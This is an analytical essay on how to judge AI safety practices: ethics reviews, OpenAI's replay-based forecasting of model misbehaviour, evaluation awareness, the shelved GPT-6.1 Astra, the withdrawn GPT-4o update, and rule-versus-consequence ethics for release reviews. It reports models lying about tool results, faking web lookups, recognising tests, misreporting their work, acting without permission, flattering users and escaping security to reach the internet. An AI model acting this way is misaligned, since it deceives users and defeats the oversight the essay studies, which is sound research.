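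Impact statements come too late to change much in a project, but asking researchers about risks earlier isn't enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funding scheme in which nanoscientists had to list the risks of their proposed projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

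Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review supplied that outside expertise. Researchers applying to a large AI grant programme at the university had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responded, and the programme released the money only after the researchers had completed the process. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues described the first year, which covered 41 proposals, in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). The panel often raised possible harms to minority groups, unrepresentative data, and unintended uses. In surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of participants felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

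This is more encouraging than the NeurIPS results because participants reported changes to their plans while there was still time to make them. But they were giving their own impressions to the people who designed the review, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research question to an extra paragraph.

Changing a plan doesn't by itself reduce harm. Suppose the panel persuades a team to test its diagnostic program on patients from more ethnic groups. The team must then do the tests, find a fault and correct it, and patients benefit only if a hospital would otherwise have used the faulty version. If 58 per cent of the 41 projects changed their plans, half of those carried out the change, and one in ten of the changes prevented a harm, the review would have prevented about one harm in its first year. That might well be worth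 the panel's time, but a survey of the researchers couldn't detect it.

The university could at least compare what each team promised the panel with what it had published or released two years after the review. NeurIPS could similarly have asked its 2020 authors whether the harms they named had happened, and whether any had happened that they didn't name.

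## Testing models before release: whether it foresees harm

OpenAI has checked its own safety tests in this way, comparing their predictions with what happened after release. Test scores can guide the decision to release a model only if models that do well in the tests also behave well once people are using them. The developer can find this out after release by counting how often the model misbehaves.

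### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study OpenAI staff published in July, compares two ways of forecasting misbehaviour. The usual way is to test a model on difficult prompts, which OpenAI takes from real requests that made earlier models misbehave. If the new model fails more often than the old one did, a reader of the system card would expect more misbehaviour after release.

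The other way is to replay ordinary conversations. If a tenant asked GPT-5.2 for help with a letter to her landlord and then, after two exchanges, asked what the law says about deposits, the researchers would keep everything up to and including that question, discard GPT-5.2's reply and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new one. An automated audit searches many such replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model then checks each reply for 20 known kinds, which range from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grading model checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the share of bad replies there with the forecast.

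The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the researchers removed identifying details first. The study left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so its main results describe ordinary chat.

### How often the forecasts were right

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Both methods covered nine kinds of banned content across three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts in seven (54 per cent), which is about what guessing would achieve.

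The gap is partly due to ties. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. This is a fault, because extremist replies became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it is different from predicting the wrong direction. Excluding ties, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts were right in seven.

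Both of the remaining disagreements were about help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while in real use such replies fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. A developer who trusted the prompts could have held back a model that was improving in real use. OpenAI had picked those prompts because earlier models failed on them, and a new model can presumably do worse on a few hundred unusual requests while doing better on the thousands that people send.

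The 92 per cent figure depends on knowing which rates changed, but before release a developer has only its tests' predictions. In the published figures, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of them (83 per cent). The difficult prompts showed a change that large in 17 cases and got the direction right in 13 (76 per cent). Measured this way, replay's advantage is much smaller. The comparison is rough, since failure rates on hand-picked prompts vary more than rates in ordinary use, but it is closer to the position of a developer deciding whether to release a model.

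The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier models only after those models had been released. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In the March forecasts, replay estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did, but chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 13 per cent of the time. For the April forecasts, after the team had corrected some errors, the figure was just under 5 per cent. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation.

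### What replay missed

Anyone can make a forecast with no extra work by assuming that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. Replay did not beat this simple forecast overall. For GPT-5.4, it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Replay came closer to the truth in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

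| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

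Replay did very well in the first row, predicting almost all of a threefold rise in lying about tools that a forecast of no change would have missed. Its worst failure is in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had looked something up. Replay underestimated the rate 21-fold, so over 100 million replies a developer would have expected 1,700 cases and got 35,200. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

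Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the product. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause. Their account is plausible, but they have not yet shown it with a new release.

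They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for "no change".

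The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, in a test run after the fact. The researchers found that auditing replayed conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But calculator hacking was fairly common. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so developers still need difficult prompts to test for rare and severe harms. These prompts show how a model behaves in a difficult situation, but they don't measure how often that situation will arise.

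### When the model can tell it is a test

Another reason to distrust the customary tests is that models recognise them. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions. In each group of customary tests, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of the sessions as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. In tests of whether a model follows its developers' intentions, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were checking on it in 62 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. On replayed conversations, all rates of this kind were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

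A good test result is weaker evidence if the model detects the test and has a reason to produce that result, though it may still behave the same way elsewhere. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably indicate how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

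Scores also depend on how the tester asks. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. This change alone moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a test of social bias, one model could score 90 per cent with the options and 99 per cent without them. If a laboratory had promised to release nothing that scored below 95 per cent, the model would have failed with the options and passed without them. Gringras stresses that the model is no safer in one form than in the other. Part of the gap may come from the marking, since a program read off the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the free ones.

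A laboratory could compare all its models in one fixed format, which helps but doesn't solve the problem, because models react differently to a change of conditions. Gringras's main experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models, tested them both with and without "scaffolds", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. One scaffold splits a task into pieces and hands them to several copies of the model. On questions about whether a model flatters its user by agreeing with him, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this scaffold than without it, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. So a ranking from plain chat may not hold for the product that people use. Gringras advises testing each configuration separately, and thinks a single overall safety score is too unreliable to decide a release.

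His experiment didn't follow any model into real use, so it can't show which format predicts harm best. Replay partly avoids this problem by using the formats users chose.

### One release stopped and another withdrawn

An accurate test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) summarises the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't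 done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's testing affects what it releases. The company gave up a product it had described as the best available at several kinds of work, and the news came out just before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for this but objects that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. His objection also matters for the track record, because if the same company runs the tests, sets the standard for passing and decides who hears the result, outsiders will learn of a stopped release mainly when the company is willing to talk about it.

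The opposite case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to the company, the update made the model try too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had done well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

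The review failed because its tests didn't cover flattery, though they may have correctly measured what they did cover. Replaying conversations might have exposed the flattery, since it turns up in everyday chat, but only if the auditors had thought of it as misbehaviour. The testers who felt uneasy had noticed something the tests didn't measure. OpenAI later said it would give such impressions more weight and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

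Tests can also change how a company handles a model without stopping it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, according to Fortune (2026), it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level, which supported the precautions it had taken while the evidence was still unclear.

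### Why a stopped release is hard to score

The GPT-4o update is easy to record as a bad model that passed testing. GPT-6.1 Astra is much harder to classify because OpenAI didn't release it, so nobody will observe what harm, if any, it would have done. It might have deleted people's files and lied about it, or users might have found it mildly annoying. Banks have the same problem with loans. They find out which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

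To an outsider, a laboratory with very good tests can have the same record as one with worthless tests. In a hypothetical example, one laboratory builds 100 models, of which 20 would do serious harm. Its tests stop 25 models, including 15 of the harmful ones, so it releases 75, and five of those do harm. A second laboratory also builds 100 models, but they are safer, and only about seven would do harm. Its tests in effect stop 25 models at random, so it also releases 75, and about five of those do harm.

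False alarms are as hard to see as successes. If OpenAI had needlessly cancelled three good models, its critics could not prove it.

Replay partly solves this problem, because it doesn't require a release. OpenAI could run old conversations through GPT-6.1 Astra and publish how often it deceived the user, next to the same figure for its predecessor. Comparing forecasts for models it did release with how those models then behaved would show how far to trust the estimate. But the faults Jain described seem to arise mostly when a model works through long tasks with tools, which are harder to replay than a chat. Replay also wouldn't estimate how many people the deception would have hurt.

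### What testing costs

In July 2026, two security tests affected outsiders. One, at OpenAI, led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The other, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, affected an open-source software project. The institute says its test caused no harm.

Both tests were meant to reveal dangerous behaviour before it could affect the public. They did reveal some, and OpenAI changed its practices as a result. But if these discoveries count in favour of testing's track record, the effects on outsiders have to count against it. Otherwise a laboratory could claim credit for finding a danger that people faced only because of the test.

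The break-in disrupted OpenAI's own work as well. The company stopped much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman. Fortune reports that it also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in. More generally, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which also harms users who would have benefited from those models.

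Developers can make tests safer by cutting the model off from the outside world, and Fortune mentions better isolation among the changes after July. But isolation tends to make a test less realistic, and unrealistic tests are worse at predicting behaviour and easier for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues write that an agent's behaviour depends on the files and services around it, which are often impossible to reconstruct exactly. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the damage that the test is supposed to forecast.

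They tried to get round this by using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. When the new model called a tool, another model made up the tool's response. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a collection of past tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change anything on them. The researchers then asked a third model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated. When the simulation used these resources, the third model chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. So tests of agents can perhaps be made both safer and more realistic, at least for programming. But the evidence comes from one company's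 own staff and code, and if a model does something entirely new, the recorded material will soon no longer cover what it does.

### What a fair record would include

Williams and colleagues propose checking three things after every release: whether any important kind of misbehaviour appeared that nobody had been tracking, whether the known kinds moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. This is a good start, and few safety practices have a comparable check. A developer could publish its forecasts in the system card and add the actual rates a few weeks later. It should finalise the forecasts before the release and show beside them the rates expected if nothing changed. GPT-4o would then fail the first check, even if every number in its tests had been accurate.

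Those checks apply only to released models. To judge the practice of testing, outsiders would also need a list of the models that a developer stopped or delayed, with the developer's estimates of what they would have done. For each decision, the list should include the result that would have changed it and whether the developer chose that threshold before seeing the scores. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update turned out to be right, but other testers must sometimes have been wrong, so the list should also include warnings that managers overruled. Finally, it should include incidents during testing and the number of tests, because two incidents in 50 tests would be much more alarming than two in 50,000.

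Someone other than the developer should be able to check the figures. To see how well an outsider could do this, Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data, and were right about which of two models was better in each category 64 per cent of the time. Outsiders can therefore make rough forecasts by themselves, but they need access to real traffic for more precise ones. The evaluators now working inside the laboratories might be able to get that access.

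Harm itself is the hardest thing to record. Nearly all the figures in this research count replies, and a rate of 35 per 100,000 implies very different harm if the replies falsely claim to have searched the web than if they help with violent crime. A developer could follow up a sample of the bad replies, for example by asking users whether they had acted on an invented fact and what happened next. Many users would not answer, including anyone who had sought help with a crime, but even a few hundred answers would begin to show how the test results relate to the harm the tests are supposed to prevent.

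## Where results and values give different advice

A laboratory has sent its last 40 releases through the two-week review. The reviewers never found a problem, and nobody has reported serious harm from any of the models. The head of engineering proposes dropping the review.

### What the empty record is worth

On results alone, the laboratory should keep the review if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost. Suppose review lowers the chance of serious harm from a release by one percentage point, and the two-week delay costs $100,000, counting wages, lost sales and what users lose by waiting. Review is then worth keeping if the harm would exceed $10 million, or 100 times the cost. Most frauds do less damage than that, but an epidemic would do far more.

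Forty releases with no catches and no accidents don't show whether review works, though the head of engineering thinks they prove that the reduction is zero. Suppose 2 per cent of releases are dangerous, and each of these causes an accident unless reviewers catch it. A release with neither a catch nor an accident must then have been harmless. The chance of that is 98 per cent whether reviewers catch half the dangerous releases or none, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The absence of accidents would slightly favour review by itself, but the absence of catches cancels this out. Someone who gave review an even chance of working before the 40 releases should still do so, and can conclude only that dangerous releases are fairly rare.

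With even odds that review works, the expected reduction is half a percentage point, so review is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 200 times the cost, or $20 million. If the managers put the harm at $15 million, they lose $25,000 on average each time they review a release. Before stopping for that reason, they could test the reviewers by slipping ten papers with known dangers in among the real ones. Reviewers who normally catch half would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 tests. If the reviewers are good, each review is worth $50,000 more than it costs, and if they are useless, the laboratory can drop the review and lose nothing further. At even odds, the test is therefore worth an average of $25,000 per release, or $1 million over the next 40 releases. The managers should pay for it before they decide, unless it is very expensive.

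### What the laboratory owes the people exposed

Someone who reasons from values would begin with the pensioner whose savings a criminal might steal with the help of a voice-copying model. The laboratory plausibly owes her a check by a competent person with no stake in the launch, and it should act on whatever that person finds. This duty does not require the check to take two weeks. If the reviewer spends six hours on each release and the release waits in a queue for the rest of that time, a two-day review would meet the same duty. On this point, someone who reasons from values may accept the head of engineering's proposal more readily than managers who rely on calculations would, provided that the laboratory replaces the old check with a shorter one.

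Results and values lead to different conclusions if even the shorter check costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose the check costs $15,000, and the worst likely harm is a fraud of $1 million. If the check lowers the chance of that fraud by half a percentage point, it prevents an average loss of only $5,000. The laboratory should drop the check if only results matter. The pensioner can object that the laboratory keeps the savings while she bears the risk without having been asked.

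The values defender's objection has limits, since care does not require unlimited effort. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause when they fail to exercise "reasonable care". How much care is reasonable surely depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, so she needs rough estimates too. For a $1 million fraud, she might settle for an hour's conversation with an outside colleague. But if a laboratory has told customers that it reviews every release, she would also insist that it tell them before it stops. Someone who judges by results would care about this only if the announcement changed what customers did or how much they trusted the laboratory later.

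### A new review, and one that fails

If the laboratory introduced its review last month, the review has no track record. The managers can still guess how much it reduces risk, perhaps from similar checks elsewhere, and run it as a trial with a fixed end date. They can appeal to care from the first day, which helps to start a habit, but people could defend almost any new precaution that way. The trial therefore needs a limit on the resources it uses as well as an end date.

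Suppose the review is old and the reviewers miss all ten planted papers. Both sides should want to end the review, but they may disagree about what to do next. The managers could spend the $100,000 wherever it prevents the most harm, perhaps on protecting the laboratory's computers from thieves. The defender of values would say that the pensioner still has her claim, so the laboratory should look for better reviewers and, if nobody can reliably spot such dangers, say so publicly.

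### When rivals have stopped

The laboratory's rivals may have dropped review already. If a rival would soon publish an equally dangerous model four times out of five, stopping a release prevents only a fifth as much harm. The one-point reduction then shrinks to 0.2 points, so the review is justified only if the harm is more than 500 times the review's cost.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thought that what others do should matter in this way. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he imagined driving in a country of anarchists who always do the opposite of what the law requires. If the law there requires driving on the left, a sensible driver keeps right. For Smart, a traffic rule matters only as information about where other cars will be.

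Brad Hooker defends the opposing view, rule-consequentialism, under which people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if generally accepted. Hooker (1990), in *Rule-consequentialism*, considers the objection that such rules can lead to bad outcomes when other people ignore them. He replies by adding a strong principle against allowing serious harm. For example, if criminals are already using a rival's voice-copying program and the laboratory has a tool that detects copied voices, the principle could require it to release the tool at once. It would not let the laboratory skip review merely to avoid losing customers. Hooker acknowledges that the principle may demand too much. A careful laboratory could spend most of its money making up for its rivals' neglect.

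If safety norms are justified by values, a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for abandoning them. A driver whose neighbours all drive drunk still owes it to pedestrians to stay sober. But some duties do lapse when others stop cooperating. For example, once someone has published a software flaw, others who found the same flaw no longer protect anyone by keeping quiet about it.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field.

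### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November Anthropic decided on its own to postpone pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training in September after one of its models got round security measures and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said that no incident prompted its own delay.

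Amodei explained the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the paragraph about it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also appealed to values, writing that Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard.

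Most of the essay argues from results. Amodei thinks the size of AI's risks depends on how developers behave, and that a company can improve its rivals' behaviour by example. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do so, these companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy", and notes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company is sincere, but they don't show that anyone is safer. Mowshowitz adds that a company that sets an example while leading the field also encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

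The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

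The group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. The group predicts that continuing this throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

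The estimate of two to three days covers only lost time, and most of Amodei's reasons concern something else. If six weeks of security work made it one percentage point less likely that a thief would copy the next model, the estimate would not change. It also leaves out any improvement in the model's alignment and the chance that a rival follows Anthropic's example. These benefits could easily matter more than three lost days, or they could be close to nothing. Anthropic could help outsiders judge by reporting in January which security work it finished and whether hired attackers could still get at the weights.

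There is also some doubt about how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic may be able to check.

The small estimate is less of a problem for the case from values. If Anthropic believed that its security was not good enough for its next model, training that model in November would have been careless, even if a rival was about to train a similar one. But the case from values doesn't explain why Anthropic chose six weeks. Häggström thinks the only safe course is to stop altogether, and he could say that a company that takes the danger this seriously owes the public far more than a short delay.

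### Choosing rules by results and following them on principle

The two justifications need not compete for the same decision. On a two-level view, results determine which norms a laboratory adopts, and its staff then follow those norms on principle. A committee might meet once a year to look at incidents, costs and the reviewers' score on planted papers, and decide whether to keep the review and how long it should last. Between meetings, a manager cannot skip the review by arguing that his release would be better off without it. This applies Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an act under it. The committee can keep the review because it has prevented harm, while the manager follows it because that is how careful people work. Project Zero changed its disclosure window in much this way in 2026, announcing the new deadlines in advance instead of renegotiating each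 report.

Nearly all philosophers who judge acts by their consequences accept some version of this. Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that no serious philosopher now recommends deciding what to do by calculating the results of each act. The reasons against doing so apply well to our manager. He seldom knows what his release will do, and finding out could cost more than the review. He may miscalculate, especially if he is in a hurry and wants to launch. If customers knew that the laboratory broke its promises whenever its calculations favoured doing so, they might stop trusting it, though philosophers disagree about whether they would.

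The entry also distinguishes two versions of the view. Suppose the manager skips the review, nobody is hurt, and users get a useful tool two weeks early. On the more common version, skipping the review was not wrong, because it turned out best, but he made the decision in a bad way. On Hooker's version it was wrong, because a justified rule forbade it. The laboratory can reprimand him on either version. Smart made a similar point with the example of a man who saves a stranger from drowning in 1938, and the stranger turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was a mistake, but we should still praise the rescuer, because we want people to keep saving others from drowning.

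A two-level system can fail if newcomers inherit the rules but never hear of the committee. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick suspected that people would behave better if utilitarians did not spread their doctrine too widely. Smart disagreed and favored openness, which suits a laboratory better because the committee depends on staff to report rules that no longer make sense.

### Rule worship

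Smart thought it absurd to keep a moral rule when we know that breaking it would do more good, and he called doing so "superstitious rule-worship". He compared the rule to a nautical almanac, the book of tables from which sailors work out their position. If the almanac were right in only 99 per cent of cases, a navigator who had time to do the full calculation, and was sure of it, would be foolish to trust the tables instead.

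Smart allowed an exception for navigators who make mistakes. Suppose the tables are right 99 times in 100, a tired navigator's own sums are right 95 times in 100, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the tables are right about five times in six. The navigator should therefore follow the tables even though he knows they are sometimes wrong. Smart thought bias had the same effect as tiredness. An unhappily married man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust the ordinary rule. A manager whose rival launches next week is in a similar position. Smart expected that we would rarely be justified in breaking a good rule, so in practice his position is close to the two-level view.

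But sometimes the case for an exception is obvious. Suppose a hospital uses the laboratory's program to read scans, the program misses a common tumour, and the team has a tested repair. A two-week review would leave patients relying on the faulty version. Anyone who insisted on the wait would deserve Smart's charge of rule worship.

Hooker can allow the repair, because his code includes the principle against allowing serious harm. Smart's charge also raises a more basic difficulty, which is that if good results justify the rules, it seems incoherent to obey a rule when obeying it makes the results worse. Hooker replied in a 2000 book that his theory begins with the conviction that people should act in ways they can defend impartially, not with a duty to produce as much good as possible. He argues that choosing rules by their results fits this and our other moral convictions better than rival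 approaches do. This removes the contradiction, but the theory then rests partly on a moral conviction that no record of outcomes could supply.

### Whether exceptions swallow the rule

Once the laboratory exempts urgent repairs, other teams will want exemptions too. One asks to exempt small updates, another to exempt models that only a few customers can use, and each request may be reasonable. If the committee grants every exemption that would improve results, its rule becomes "review each release unless review would do more harm than good". The manager must then make the calculation that the rule was supposed to spare him, and he loses one of the benefits that Scheffler saw in traditions. Smart made this objection to rule-based theories in general. If one of the rules is to do whatever has the best results, it conflicts with each of the others whenever following that other rule isn't best,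 and the theory reduces to case-by-case judgement.

Hooker replies that we should judge a rule by what would happen if nearly everyone absorbed it, taking into account the burden of teaching it. In the 2000 book he supposes that 90 per cent of people in each new generation absorb the rule. A rule with dozens of exceptions is hard to learn and easy to misapply, and other people can't predict what its followers will do. The best rules therefore have few exceptions, even though someone who never made a mistake would get better answers from a longer list of exceptions.

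This is a strong reply for a field whose newcomers learn largely by imitation. A doctoral student can pick up "ask an outsider to read it first" from her supervisor, but not a rule with 40 clauses. The reply is weaker where software applies the rule, because an AI model could check a release against 400 exceptions without anyone having to memorise them. Even then, managers might write exceptions to suit themselves, and outsiders would struggle to know what the laboratory had promised.

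The laboratory could keep one exception, for urgent repairs, require approval from somebody outside the team that wants to launch, and log each use. If teams use the exception for two releases out of 40, the rule is still in effect, but if they use it for 20, it no longer is, even if it remains the written policy.

### Which results to count

The committee on the upper level still has to decide what counts as a good result, and it can't do that from records alone. Suppose a review delays a writing tool by two weeks, which costs a million users ten cents each, or $100,000 in all. Skipping it adds one percentage point to the chance that criminals will use the tool to cheat 100 pensioners of $60,000 each. That raises the expected loss by $60,000, so skipping the review is better if the committee simply adds up the losses.

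Many people would reject that calculation, because ten cents means almost nothing to a user and $60,000 may be everything a pensioner has. Some consequentialists give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a weight of five as an example, which here would raise the pensioners' expected loss to $300,000 and favour review. It also notes that nobody has a good way to choose between five and, say, four or ten. In this case all three favour review, as does any weight above about 1.7.

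The committee could count a broken promise as a bad result in itself, even if nobody suffers. Both the case from results and the case from values would then count against a laboratory that quietly drops a review it promised to customers. But according to the entry, a theory that simply adds justice to its list of good results has not explained why justice matters. The committee would have to take that explanation from the case from values, and anyone who disagreed would reopen the argument by disputing how much a promise should weigh.

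Values therefore help determine which results count and how much, but they don't affect how many planted papers the reviewers catch. The committee could cheat by choosing weights that favour the rule it already prefers, so it should set both the weights and the definition of harm before anyone looks at the record.
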